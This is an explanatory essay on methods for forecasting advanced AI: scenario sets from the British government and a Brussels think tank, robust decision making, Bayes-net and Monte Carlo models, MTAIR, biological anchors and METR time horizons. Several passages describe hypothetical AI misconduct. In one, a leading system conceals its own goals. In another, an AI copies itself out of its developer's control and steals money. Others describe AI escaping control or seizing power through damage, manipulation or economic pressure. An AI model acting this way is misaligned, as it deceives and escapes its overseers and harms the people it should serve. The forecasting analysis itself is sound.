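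In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. AI remains mostly an assistant in Slow Burn. In Open Frontier, systems that anyone can download come close to the best private ones, which spreads the economic benefits but also helps criminals and hostile states. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. Employers in Augmented Growth keep people involved in most of this work, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, they automate whole roles, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. Because these two scenarios have the same capability score, a ministry can see that the number of jobs lost depends on much besides what AI can do. In Take-Off, automated research produces systems that outperform experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029, and the leading system conceals goals of its own.

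The office left out any new action by the British government because the scenarios are meant to test such actions. It also left estimates of likelihood out of the project's scope. None of the five scenarios describes a standstill, because even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially more capable than that of 2026. The scenarios also generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use, although the office acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could prevent this.

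The most consequential gap is the lack of a scenario in which AI is both extremely capable and secure. Only Take-Off has a capability score of 5, and its security score is 1. The 2023 set came closer to filling this gap, because its nearest counterpart to Take-Off scored 4 on safety, though that scenario also involved a risk of misaligned AI. The office lowered the score when it merged two of the older scenarios. Ministries now have no scenario for testing answers about who should control safe superhuman AI or how to share the wealth it produces.

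### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used a similar method between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 factors and kept nine that were important for policy and as independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash because backlash mostly acts through other factors, such as an international agreement, and job losses because they mostly follow from what AI can do.

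The Centre turned the nine into yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster, another is whether one developer leads all others by at least a year, and a third is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models. The nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers.

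To shorten the list, the researchers looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in futures without automated AI research, because they thought governments would not see AI as urgent enough to race for. That rule is open to doubt, since governments have raced to build weapons that did not yet exist. The four rules the Centre describes would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The researchers then grouped the rest into about ten narratives, a number they chose partly to avoid overwhelming readers. The four rules therefore shortened the list by a smaller factor than the judgements about which futures were similar enough to merge and which mattered to policymakers.

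After consulting 20 experts, the Centre settled on five scenarios with two endings each:

- **Plateau:** AI developers run short of good training data, and progress slows. AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool in one ending. In the other, hackers remove the safeguards from a powerful system whose weights are public.
- **Big AI:** A few American companies dominate with capable AI agents that still need human oversight. Either these agents drive economic growth at the expense of workers, or the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.
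- **Diplomacy:** An AI system copies itself out of its developer's control and steals about $140,000 before the authorities contain it. Alarmed governments cooperate, and this leads either to a treaty that licenses advanced AI or to a fragile pause.
- **Arms Race:** The United States and China back rival projects, and end up either at war over Taiwan or in a long stand-off.
- **Take-off:** AI research becomes fully automated, and AI then either brings rapid progress or escapes human control.

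The Centre originally assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Experts persuaded it that a long stand-off was also possible, so the Arms Race scenario has a second ending.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives the five scenarios approximate positions on a chart, with the speed of AI progress on the vertical axis and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is on the horizontal axis. Plateau is the slowest scenario, with the computing power of the largest training run growing at first by a factor of 2.5 a year, and Take-off is the fastest, with a factor of 3.5. Diplomacy and Arms Race share a factor of 3.25 and make the same progress in automating AI research until 2027. They differ mainly in how governments react to AI and to each other, which neither axis measures. The chart helps readers remember the scenarios, but someone who used it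 to judge how well they cover the possible futures would miss the choice between cooperation and rivalry.

The Centre also included no scenario in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did not consider this future unlikely, but it thought misuse more relevant to policy. The British set pairs its most open future with a security score of 2. A minister deciding whether to restrict powerful open models would therefore see their benefits only alongside serious harm, and could easily underestimate how much would be lost by banning them. The Centre for Future Generations writes in *The future of AI* that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because it expects wider use of existing AI alone to transform society.

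### How much five scenarios can cover

Six factors with three possible values each produce 729 combinations, and five scenarios cover 0.7% of them. On the five-point scale that the British office uses, there are 15,625 combinations, and five scenarios cover 0.03%. These percentages understate coverage, because many combinations are implausible and readers can also learn from a scenario about similar futures.

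How many futures a scenario can stand for depends on how closely it must resemble them. If a scenario is a good enough guide to any future that differs from it in at most one of the six factors, it stands for 13 combinations, which are itself and 12 others, because each factor could take either of two other values. Five scenarios then cover at most 65 combinations, or 9% of the total. If a scenario is still a good guide when two factors differ, it stands for 73 combinations, and five could cover half of the total. How close the resemblance must be depends on the decision. A plan for retraining clerks might work equally well whether two companies or ten make the AI, but a plan for regulating AI companies would not.

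Small sets of scenarios have particular trouble showing how factors interact. Two factors with three values each have nine combinations, and five scenarios can show at most five of them. In the British set, if scores of 1 and 2 count as low, 3 as middling, and 4 and 5 as high, only four of the nine combinations of capability and security appear. The scenarios pair high capability only with low security, so readers may conclude that high capability always comes with low security. But according to the office's own evidence, security usually lags behind capability, and yet poor security could also push countries to cooperate, which would then improve it.

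Planners could add scenarios, but readers can keep only a few in mind. Covering only the likely futures might also be enough, even if they make up few of the combinations. To check whether a set covers them, someone has to estimate how likely the futures are.

### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Climate researchers argued about this at the start of the century. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) recounts that the researchers who developed the scenarios used six computer models and maintained that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the results.

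The climatologist Stephen Schneider disagreed, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises the reasoning on his side. If experts do not supply probabilities, decision-makers will invent their own, without the techniques that experts have for controlling known biases. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), by contrast, argued in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

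In 2001, some climate modellers who needed a probability distribution for future warming treated 35 of the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely. Equal weighting makes the probability of a future depend on how many scenarios describe it. A reader who gave the five British scenarios equal weight would give Take-Off 20%. If the office had written Take-Off as two scenarios with different endings, the same reader would give it two sixths, or 33%, without having learned anything about AI.

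Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, raises a further objection. In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, he starts from the fact that emissions become harder to predict further into the future, as economies, politics and technology change. In 2008, he and a colleague argued that detailed scenarios without probabilities convey this uncertainty poorly. Past energy projections had been systematically overconfident, and the two expected scenarios to make the problem worse. Detail encourages the conjunction fallacy and makes it harder to imagine other routes to the same outcome. A set of scenarios meant to broaden people's thinking could therefore leave them with too narrow a range of futures.

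In Tetlock's experiment, imagining scenarios raised experts' probabilities for every outcome. This result and the earlier finding both suggest that people give too much weight to the futures they have just pictured, although the two seem at first to conflict. A forecaster whose probabilities must add up to 100%, with a separate entry for "none of these", at least has to notice what the scenarios leave out.

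One argument against using probabilities is that the evidence for them may be too weak. Lempert and colleagues describe climate change as a problem of deep uncertainty, meaning that decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the inputs to their models are, or how to value the results. Experts asked for probabilities in such a case may give inaccurate ones, and politicians tend to trust whichever experts share their priorities. People may also treat a probability distribution as a fact about the future when it is only a summary of opinion.

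These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but not to leave out likelihoods altogether. An expert who gives a scenario a 5% to 40% chance conveys both an opinion and how weak the evidence is. The IPCC accepted in its Third Assessment Report, for which the 40 scenarios were written, that subjective probabilities are unavoidable for many potentially important climate events.

Authors who decline to give probabilities still judge how likely scenarios are. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it. It still discarded some combinations as implausible, in effect giving them a probability close to zero. The Government Office for Science expects frontier AI to remain highly concentrated in a few companies. This makes the Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete, less likely than it would otherwise seem, but readers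 have to infer this.

Probabilities also make it easier to revise a set of scenarios as evidence arrives, because without them readers can only keep a scenario or drop it. In the Centre's Plateau scenario, progress levels off in 2026. The British office reported in June 2026 that capabilities had advanced dramatically since 2023, and cited an estimate that leading systems could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time. A forecaster who had given Plateau a 30% chance could lower it to 10%.

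### Robust decision making

Robust decision making tries to avoid the dispute by starting from the choice that someone has to make. Robert Lempert, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, helped to develop it. In the usual approach, which Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act", analysts first estimate the probabilities of different futures and then rank policies by their expected results. Robust decision making reverses the order:

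1. Analysts start with the policies that are available.
2. A computer generates a large number of plausible futures, often thousands, and calculates how each policy would do in each.
3. The analysts look for a robust policy, one that does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of these futures.
4. They work out what the futures in which it does badly have in common, and look for cheap ways to protect against them.
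5. They report how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

Suppose there are only three possible futures, and a government can wait, build a flexible system of monitoring and emergency powers, or start a crash programme to prepare for superhuman AI. The table gives invented figures for the total cost of each policy, including the damage it fails to prevent, in billions of pounds.

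| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| Flexible system | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Crash programme | 10 | 10 | 12 |

One common test uses regret, which is how much more the chosen policy costs than the best policy for the future that occurs. Waiting has its largest regret in a take-off, where it costs £60 billion and the crash programme costs £12 billion, a difference of £48 billion. The crash programme's largest regret is £10 billion, if progress slows. The flexible system's largest regret is £8 billion, in a take-off, so it is the most robust policy by this test.

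So far the analysis has used no probabilities, but it can show which ones would change the choice. Let p be the probability of a take-off, and suppose that progress otherwise continues. The flexible system then has an expected cost of 3(1 − p) + 20p, and the crash programme 10(1 − p) + 12p. The two are equal when p is 7/15, or about 47%. If progress otherwise slows, they are equal at 50%. Waiting has a lower expected cost than the flexible system only if the probability of a take-off is below about 5% and progress would otherwise probably slow. The flexible system therefore has the lowest expected cost for any probability of take-off from 5% to 46%, however the remaining probability is divided. Officials whose estimates of that probability range from 10% to 40% can therefore support the same policy.

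Lempert and colleagues give a climate example of the same kind of result. An analysis might show that one policy beats another whenever climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, is more likely to be above 3.5 °C than below it. Scientists who disagree about the exact probability distribution may still agree about which side of 3.5 °C is more likely.

Robust decision making still relies partly on judgements of probability. Lempert and colleagues write that its methods "are not averse to the use of probabilities", and they accept that analysts make subjective choices about which models, ranges and policies to include. Those choices can change which policy looks best. Suppose we add a fourth future to the table, in which a later government abuses the emergency powers and the flexible system costs £80 billion, while waiting costs nothing and the crash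 programme costs £10 billion. The flexible system would then have the highest maximum regret of the three policies, and the crash programme the lowest. That future belongs in the table only if it is likely enough to take seriously. Counting the futures in which a policy does well involves a similar judgement, because a simple count treats all futures as equally likely.

The method reduces how much people have to agree on. They need probabilities only for the uncertainties that could change the decision, and often they need to know only whether each probability is above or below some threshold. This is most useful when people can take precautions that require little sacrifice. Lempert and colleagues think the usual approach is probably better when scientists can define the problem well or when there are few ways to hedge.

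The British office's advice to test a policy against all five of its scenarios is a small, informal version of the same exercise. A policy that passes may still fail in a future that the scenarios leave out, such as one with highly capable and secure AI, so Lempert and colleagues want reviewers to ask which plausible futures and policies the analysts neglected. Some decisions also still depend on the probabilities. If the officials in the example think a take-off has between a 30% and a 60% chance, their range includes the point at which the crash programme becomes the better choice, and they need a better estimate before they can choose.

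## How separate uncertainties are combined into one probability distribution

A forecaster can estimate the probability of something as complicated as an AI take-off by splitting the question into factors, estimating each one, and using a computer to calculate what the estimates jointly imply. The result covers every combination of the chosen factors, which a handful of written scenarios cannot do. Rayhawk and colleagues proposed this approach for AI in their 2009 paper and built a website where anyone could try it.

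### Objections to stories and simple trends

Rayhawk and colleagues objected that it takes a great many qualitative scenarios to represent the plausible outcomes, and that even experts are overconfident in the ones that are easiest to picture. They wrote that, as a result, policymakers usually neglect a broad "everything else" category of events.

They also thought that simple trend extrapolation could easily fail, because conditions change after the period the data covers. They still used trends, but treated how long each would last as one more uncertainty. For example, the price of computing fell steadily while manufacturers could keep shrinking transistors, but that record does not show what happens once they can't, or after a war that destroys the chip factories.

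### The Uncertain Future

The website The Uncertain Future showed visitors what their own beliefs implied about when human-level AI would arrive. The Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, a note that accompanies the software, dates most of the work to the summer of 2008. The front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the problem into four parts: whether human-level AI is possible at all, how long it would take if nothing dramatic intervened, how a catastrophe would affect research, and whether enhancing human intelligence would speed it up.

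Visitors entered a probability distribution for each factor instead of a best guess. The factors included the computing power needed to model a brain, the budget of the best-funded project, the risk of nuclear war and the end of Moore's law, the pattern in which the number of transistors that fit cheaply on a chip doubles about every two years. Experts' opinions appeared beside the questions, so a visitor who knew nothing about nuclear risk could use an expert's estimate.

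Suppose that Maria, the imaginary forecaster, wants to know the chances for 2040. With invented inputs, and leaving out the enhancement of human intelligence, the calculation goes like this:

1. Maria gives a 90% chance that human-level AI is possible. Her other answers imply a 60% chance that the best-funded project can afford enough hardware by 2040, and a 40% chance that neuroscientists know enough about the brain by then. The formula in *A5 Math*, part of the site's documentation, multiplies the three, which gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 22%, for AI that copies the brain.
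2. She gives a 30% chance to AI of any other design. The formula for either kind, in *A6 Math*, adds the two probabilities and subtracts their product, so that futures with both kinds of AI do not count twice. The result is 0.22 + 0.30 − 0.22 × 0.30, or 45%.
3. She gives nuclear war a 5% chance and other disasters 10%. The same formula gives 14.5% for a disaster of some kind.
4. The last formula, in *A10 Math*, combines AI with disaster and gives 53%.

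The 53% is the chance that either AI or a disaster has ended business as usual by 2040, while the chance of AI is 45%. The site repeated the calculation for each year up to 2070 and plotted the results as a curve.

The 60% for hardware in the first step also comes from a calculation. If modelling a brain takes 10¹⁸ computations per second and the project has $1 billion, then each dollar has to buy 10⁹ computations per second. Maria is unsure how much computation a brain model needs and how large the budget will be, so this threshold is a probability distribution. The computer compares it with a distribution for how much computing power a dollar will buy in 2040.

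### Bayes nets

Rayhawk and colleagues built the model as a form of Bayes net, a diagram of uncertain factors joined by arrows. An arrow from funding to hardware means that the probability of having enough hardware depends on how much funding there is. For each factor, the forecaster supplies a probability for every possible state of the factors that point to it. In this invented example, arrows run from funding to both hardware and knowledge of the brain:

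| | Funding is plentiful (50% chance) | Funding is scarce (50% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Enough hardware by 2040 | 80% | 40% |
| Enough knowledge by 2040 | 60% | 20% |

No arrow connects hardware and knowledge, so once the forecaster knows the level of funding, learning about one does not change the probability of the other. The chance of having both is 48% (0.8 × 0.6) if funding is plentiful and 8% (0.4 × 0.2) if it is scarce, which averages to 28%. A forecaster who ignored funding and multiplied the overall chances of hardware (60%) and knowledge (40%) would get 24%.

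A Bayes net also shows how news about one factor should affect beliefs about the others. If the hardware arrives, the chance that funding was plentiful rises from 50% to 67%, because plentiful funding accounts for 40 of the 60 percentage points in the hardware's original probability. This in turn raises the chance of enough knowledge from 40% to 47%.

The diagram greatly reduces the number of probabilities a forecaster must estimate. Twenty yes-or-no factors have 1,048,576 possible combinations, too many for anyone to estimate a probability for each. If at most two arrows point to any factor, the forecaster needs no more than 80 probabilities.

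An ordinary Bayes net includes the passage of time only if the forecaster adds a copy of each factor for every year. In the continuous-time form, which Rayhawk and colleagues took from Uri Nodelman's 2007 thesis, factors can change at any moment, at rates that depend on the current state of other factors. If an event happens at a constant rate r per year, the probability that it has happened within t years is 1 − e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. A breakthrough with a rate of 0.05 a year has a 39% chance of arriving within ten years. If better research methods double the rate after five years, rt becomes 5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.10, or 0.75, and the chance rises to 53%.

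The Uncertain Future handled war in this way. According to *A8 Math*, its designers also gave the world an unknown but constant "disaster-proneness", so a world that is surprisingly prone to nuclear war in 2010 is still surprisingly prone in 2070. This lowers the chance of at least one war for a given average rate. If the rate is known to be 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in 60 years is 45%. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% for the whole period, the average is still 1%, but the chance is 37%. Some of the extra risk in the war-prone world is of second and third wars, which do not affect whether there has been at least one.

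### Monte Carlo sampling

The Uncertain Future was able to calculate its results directly from formulas because its designers had chosen distributions that are easy to combine. For more complicated models, forecasters usually use Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the model many times with randomly chosen inputs and counting how often each outcome occurs.

Suppose that transformative AI needs some multiple of the computing power available today. The multiple lies between 10 and 100,000, and is as likely to fall between 10 and 100 as between 10,000 and 100,000. The available computing power grows by a factor of two, three or four each year, with equal probability. The computer then does the following:

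1. It draws a random value for each input, with likelier values coming up more often.
2. It calculates the arrival date from those values.
3. It saves the date and starts again with new values, perhaps 10,000 times.
4. It counts the runs in which AI arrives by each date.

| Run | Computing power needed, compared with today | Growth each year | Years until arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 3 times | 6.3 |
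| 2 | 50,000 times | 2 times | 15.6 |
| 3 | 20 times | 4 times | 2.2 |

Transformative AI arrives within five years in about 3,250 of 10,000 runs, so the probability of arrival by then is about 32%. It arrives within ten years in about 8,150 runs, and the median arrival time is about six and a half years. Each run is a very short scenario, and the distribution comes from counting how often each arrival time occurs across thousands of them.

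Chance affects the count only slightly. With 10,000 runs, the five-year figure will usually be within half a percentage point of what the inputs imply. Four times as many runs would halve this error but would not correct a wrong input.

### The mainline and its alternatives

Rayhawk and colleagues found that many users gave their own mainline less than half of the total probability. Suppose a mainline depends on three independent factors: Moore's law lasts as long as expected, modelling a brain takes no more computing power than expected, and no major war intervenes. If each has a 70% chance of going as expected, the probability that all three do is 0.7³, or 34%. The probability that exactly one goes wrong is 44%, that exactly two do is 19%, and that all three do is 3%.

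These figures depend on the factors being independent. The Uncertain Future also assumes independence, though its *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that this is unrealistic. Researchers might discover, for instance, that a working copy of a brain has to include every neuron, which would increase both the computing power and the neuroscience required. A forecaster who is generally too optimistic about technology will also tend to be wrong about many inputs in the same direction.

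Suppose there is an even chance that the forecaster understands technology well. If so, each factor has a 90% chance of going as expected, and if not, each has a 50% chance. Each factor still has a 70% chance overall, but the mainline scenario now has a 43% chance. The table compares this with the extreme cases.

| How the three factors are related | All go as expected | None goes as expected |
|---|---|---|
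| At most one can go wrong | 10% | 0% |
| Independent | 34% | 3% |
| Shared dependence on the forecaster's understanding | 43% | 6% |
| All go right or wrong together | 70% | 30% |

The same 70% estimates are therefore compatible with anything from a 10% to a 70% chance for the mainline. When factors tend to go right or wrong together, both extreme outcomes become more likely. AI could come very early if every technology advances faster than expected, or stagnation could last for decades if they all advance more slowly. The designers warned that their model gave too little probability to both extremes.

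Correlation also widens a distribution of dates. Suppose AI requires three successive stages, each expected to take five years with a standard deviation of two years. (In a bell curve, about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the middle.) The expected total is 15 years whether or not the stages are related. The standard deviation of the total is about 3.5 years if the stages are independent, because delays in one often offset gains in another, but six years if they all run early or late together.

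### How one wide input can dominate

Most inputs to The Uncertain Future had a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. The quantity is then as likely to fall below a tenth of its median as to exceed ten times its median. This distribution has a heavy upper tail, and it suits quantities whose order of magnitude a forecaster may not know, such as the computing power needed to model a brain.

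In another version of the example with three independent five-year stages, two stages have a standard deviation of only one year. The third requires a conceptual breakthrough, so Maria gives it a log-normal distribution, still with a median of five years but with about a two-thirds chance of taking between 1.25 and 20 years. The median total is still about 15 years, but the total now has a 7% chance of exceeding 50 years. With three bell curves, that chance would be practically zero. The mean wait for the breakthrough is 13 years because a few extremely long waits pull up the average.

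The breakthrough accounts for more than 99% of the total's variance (the square of the standard deviation), so refining the estimates for the other two stages would barely change Maria's forecast. She would do better to look for evidence about the breakthrough or check whether the tail of its distribution is realistic, since doubling the chance of a very long wait would roughly double the chance that AI takes more than 50 years.

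Multiplying very uncertain inputs can mislead people. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the example of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several uncertain quantities. Using a single best guess for each quantity can suggest that the galaxy is full of life, which makes it puzzling that we have detected none. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed in 2018 that this is no longer surprising once the calculation includes the full uncertainty. The average can be large even if the most likely number is zero. For example, a 90% chance of no civilisations and a 10% chance of 1,000 gives an average of 100.

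In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates applies similar reasoning to catastrophes caused by AI and argues that "means are misleading" when uncertain probabilities range over several orders of magnitude. He puts the best estimate of the risk at about 1.6%. But the mean still matters for some purposes. If a risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the median is 1%, while the overall probability of the catastrophe is the mean, 3.7%. Someone buying insurance should use 3.7%, even though the true risk is probably lower.

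### Where the method breaks

Rayhawk and colleagues let users change the numbers in their model but not the links between its variables. For example, the model included a link from better human intelligence to faster AI research but none from better human intelligence to more or fewer disasters, so a user who believed in the second link could not add it.

The Uncertain Future shows how quickly a forecasting model's structure can become outdated. It asked detailed questions about AI that copies the brain, but only one question, about the arrival date, for every other kind, which it described as AI that programmers design from a theory of intelligence. Large language models fit neither description well, because developers train them on huge amounts of text without copying a brain or having a full theory of intelligence. Most of the detail in The Uncertain Future therefore concerned a route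 that the leading AI companies did not take. Users could still have given a good date in answer to the single question, but they got no help in estimating it.

A model can also leave out a variable because nobody has thought of it. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, estimated the probabilities of many events that might lead to an existential catastrophe, and included an entry for things its members were probably not thinking of. Although the group had tried hard to list everything, it gave this entry one of the highest probabilities. The Uncertain Future similarly had an entry for disasters other than nuclear war. Such an entry cannot show which events would delay AI or how they would affect the other factors.

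Most of the inputs are guesses, but the designers argued in the FAQ that people already act on such guesses. A pedestrian who looks left and right for cars, but not up for falling anvils, has judged cars more probable without any data on anvils. The designers also warned that people are generally overconfident and stay too close to any number they have just seen, including the site's default values. They advised users to widen their distributions and answer the questions again later, since the average of two guesses is often better than either.

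A precise output can hide how weak these guesses are. Maria's three 70% estimates give her mainline a 34.3% chance, but if each estimate could be ten percentage points too high or too low, the chance could be anywhere from 22% to 51%. Using ranges for the inputs helps only partly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts for a best guess and a confidence interval for each parameter, but notes that the interval covers the expert's uncertainty only "within the bounds of the model".

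Splitting a question into parts may not produce a better answer than asking it directly. A related proposal, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, divides cyber risk into how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. With 100 attempts a year, a 2% chance of success and £5 million of damage per success, the expected loss is £10 million a year. A commenter asked whether experts who knew what an AI could do might give a better estimate if asked for the total directly. Jakub Krys, one of the developers, replied that the detailed questions had worked better in the team's workshops. He said that whether a model can reliably combine the detailed answers into a total was a separate problem.

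The Uncertain Future offers a more modest defence of splitting an estimate into parts, which holds even if the split estimate is no more accurate. If Maria's overall impression is a 20% chance of AI by 2040 and her separate estimates imply 45%, at least one of those figures is wrong, and she knows to look for the mistake. She may have combined the parts badly in her head, or her overall impression may reflect something the model leaves out. Two people who disagree can also compare their separate estimates to find out whether they differ over hardware, neuroscience or war.

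### What a larger model added

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, or MTAIR, took up this last use on a larger scale. David Manheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, introduced it as an attempt to map the disagreements about catastrophic risks from advanced AI and to turn the map into software that could include probabilities. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a model that covers:

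- arguments from analogy and general expectations about AI;
- different technical routes to high-level machine intelligence;
- whether progress would be gradual, sudden or self-reinforcing;
- whether training would produce systems that pursue goals of their own;
- how much safety research would help;
- ways in which people could lose control.

The Uncertain Future mostly modelled events up to the arrival of AI, while MTAIR also modelled what might happen afterwards. MTAIR represented disagreements about how the model should be structured, too. Two researchers who give different dates for superintelligence disagree about a number. But if one thinks AI will be safe by default and the other thinks almost no possible AI would be safe, they need different models of what safety research can achieve. The team wanted to include both views because a decision-maker who can't settle the dispute is still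 uncertain which view is right.

The team also planned to include what it called meta-uncertainties, such as the reliability of long-term forecasts and the chance that its own model had the wrong structure. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that a user who distrusted long-term forecasting could give less weight to all of the model's results. The user would have to decide how much less, and the model contains no data for calculating the amount.

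Before asking experts for numbers, the team had to find out whether the experts meant the same things by the same words, so it tried an exercise in which people sort cards with AI terms into groups and explain their choices. The researchers had tested it only among themselves and had not worked out how to summarise the results clearly. They were also unsure who counted as an expert. Safety researchers know the arguments best. People who aren't already worried about a risk may not understand the question, but leaving them out would bias the answer. The team accepted that its map of the arguments might be more valuable than any numbers it produced.

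Later work within MTAIR did produce numbers, using an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that divides an AI catastrophe into a chain of steps. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the result and reports that experts asked for the same probability often differ dramatically, with one answering 15% and another 80%. The average of those two is 47.5%, which neither expert believes. The team therefore added another distribution to represent the variation among experts, so that users could see the disagreement as well as the average, though this does not show which experts are right.

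The developers hoped that a shared model would make the debate less polarised. They pointed to a dispute over old oil platforms off the coast of California, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after analysts introduced a model. That example is encouraging, but those organisations were choosing what to do with platforms that already existed, whereas people who disagree about AI often disagree about whether the technology being modelled will ever exist.

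When one of the researchers discussed the Carlsmith model with a group of fellows, the fellows questioned its steps as well as its numbers. In one step, AI causes a trillion dollars of damage on the way to taking control. The fellows said an AI might instead gain power legally, or through manipulation and economic pressure, perhaps without ever causing that much visible damage. They also wanted to split the step about the difficulty of making AI safe, because a world with one dangerous system might also contain safe ones that help defend against it. Changing the probabilities in the original chain would not add these possibilities.

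*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of key parameters are still in dispute. A forecaster can run models with different structures and compare the results. If one model gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and another gives 60%, weighting them equally produces 40%, but the choice of equal weights is also a guess.

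## How trends in AI capability are turned into dates

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster picks a quantity that has grown steadily, decides what level of it would amount to transformative AI or some narrower milestone, and calculates when growth will reach that level. Forecasters disagree about which quantity to use, what level is enough, and whether growth will continue at the same pace. Changing the answer to any of these questions can move the date by years.

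### Brains, evolution and base rates

Kurzweil compared the price of computing with the power of human brains. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, refined his idea in a report on what she called biological anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, whereas Kurzweil had considered only how much it would take to run one.

Cotra's lowest anchor was the learning a person does while growing up. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to mature, the total is 10²⁴ operations. Her highest anchor was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The anchors in between used the size of the genome or of neural networks comparable to a brain. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and compared the resulting distribution with the computation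 that the largest projects could afford each year, given cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median for transformative AI was about 2050.

The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If the computation available to a project grew tenfold every two years, getting from one to the other would take 34 years. The date therefore depends heavily on the weights, which were Cotra's judgement.

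Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson later used the same method to set the training requirement in his Full Takeoff Model, which also accounts for AI's help with AI research. With his settings, the model predicted 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with newer data his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040 by 2022.

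Davidson had earlier tried a method that needs no theory of how AI works. His 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" starts from how often ambitious research fields reach their goals. It treats each year since AI research began in 1956 as a failed attempt at artificial general intelligence. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, then the chance in the next year, after n years of failure, is:

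1 / (300 + n)

After 64 years without success, from 1956 to 2019, this gives a 1 in 364 chance of success in 2020 and about a 4% chance between 2020 and 2035. Davidson also counted attempts by the number of researchers and the amount of computation. Both were growing quickly, and his central estimate rose to about 8% by 2036.

The first-year chance of 1 in 300 is also a judgement. If it were one half, the same record of failure would give about 20% over 16 years. The formula counts only whether anyone has succeeded, so it gives the same answer after a year of dramatic progress as after a year of none. It is therefore a poor guide for someone who can measure progress directly, though it offers a starting point to someone who knows little else.

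### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the AI will succeed half the time. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI takes to do it. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed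 results on the rest.

METR has each system attempt every task several times and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and a β of 0.6 roughly reproduces its results. With these values, the formula gives it a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour task, 82% on a one-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data, puts its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, at about 70 minutes.

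Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the time they take to double is about constant. In January 2026 METR published estimates from a larger set of tasks and found that this doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. To extrapolate, a forecaster might set a target of 2,000 hours, about one working year. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 takes about 7.4 doublings, because 12 × 2^7.4 is about 2,000.

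| Trend line starts in | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | Early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | Late 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | Late 2027 |

The choice of trend line moves the date by about 26 months. At 131 days per doubling, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by 14 months, to the end of 2029.

Whether the fast rate will last depends on what caused it. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its computing power increases it fiftyfold, but can then at most double it without buying more computers. Kokotajlo made the same argument in December 2025. By April 2026, new systems had kept to the fast trend, and he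 had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time.

### What the measurements can support

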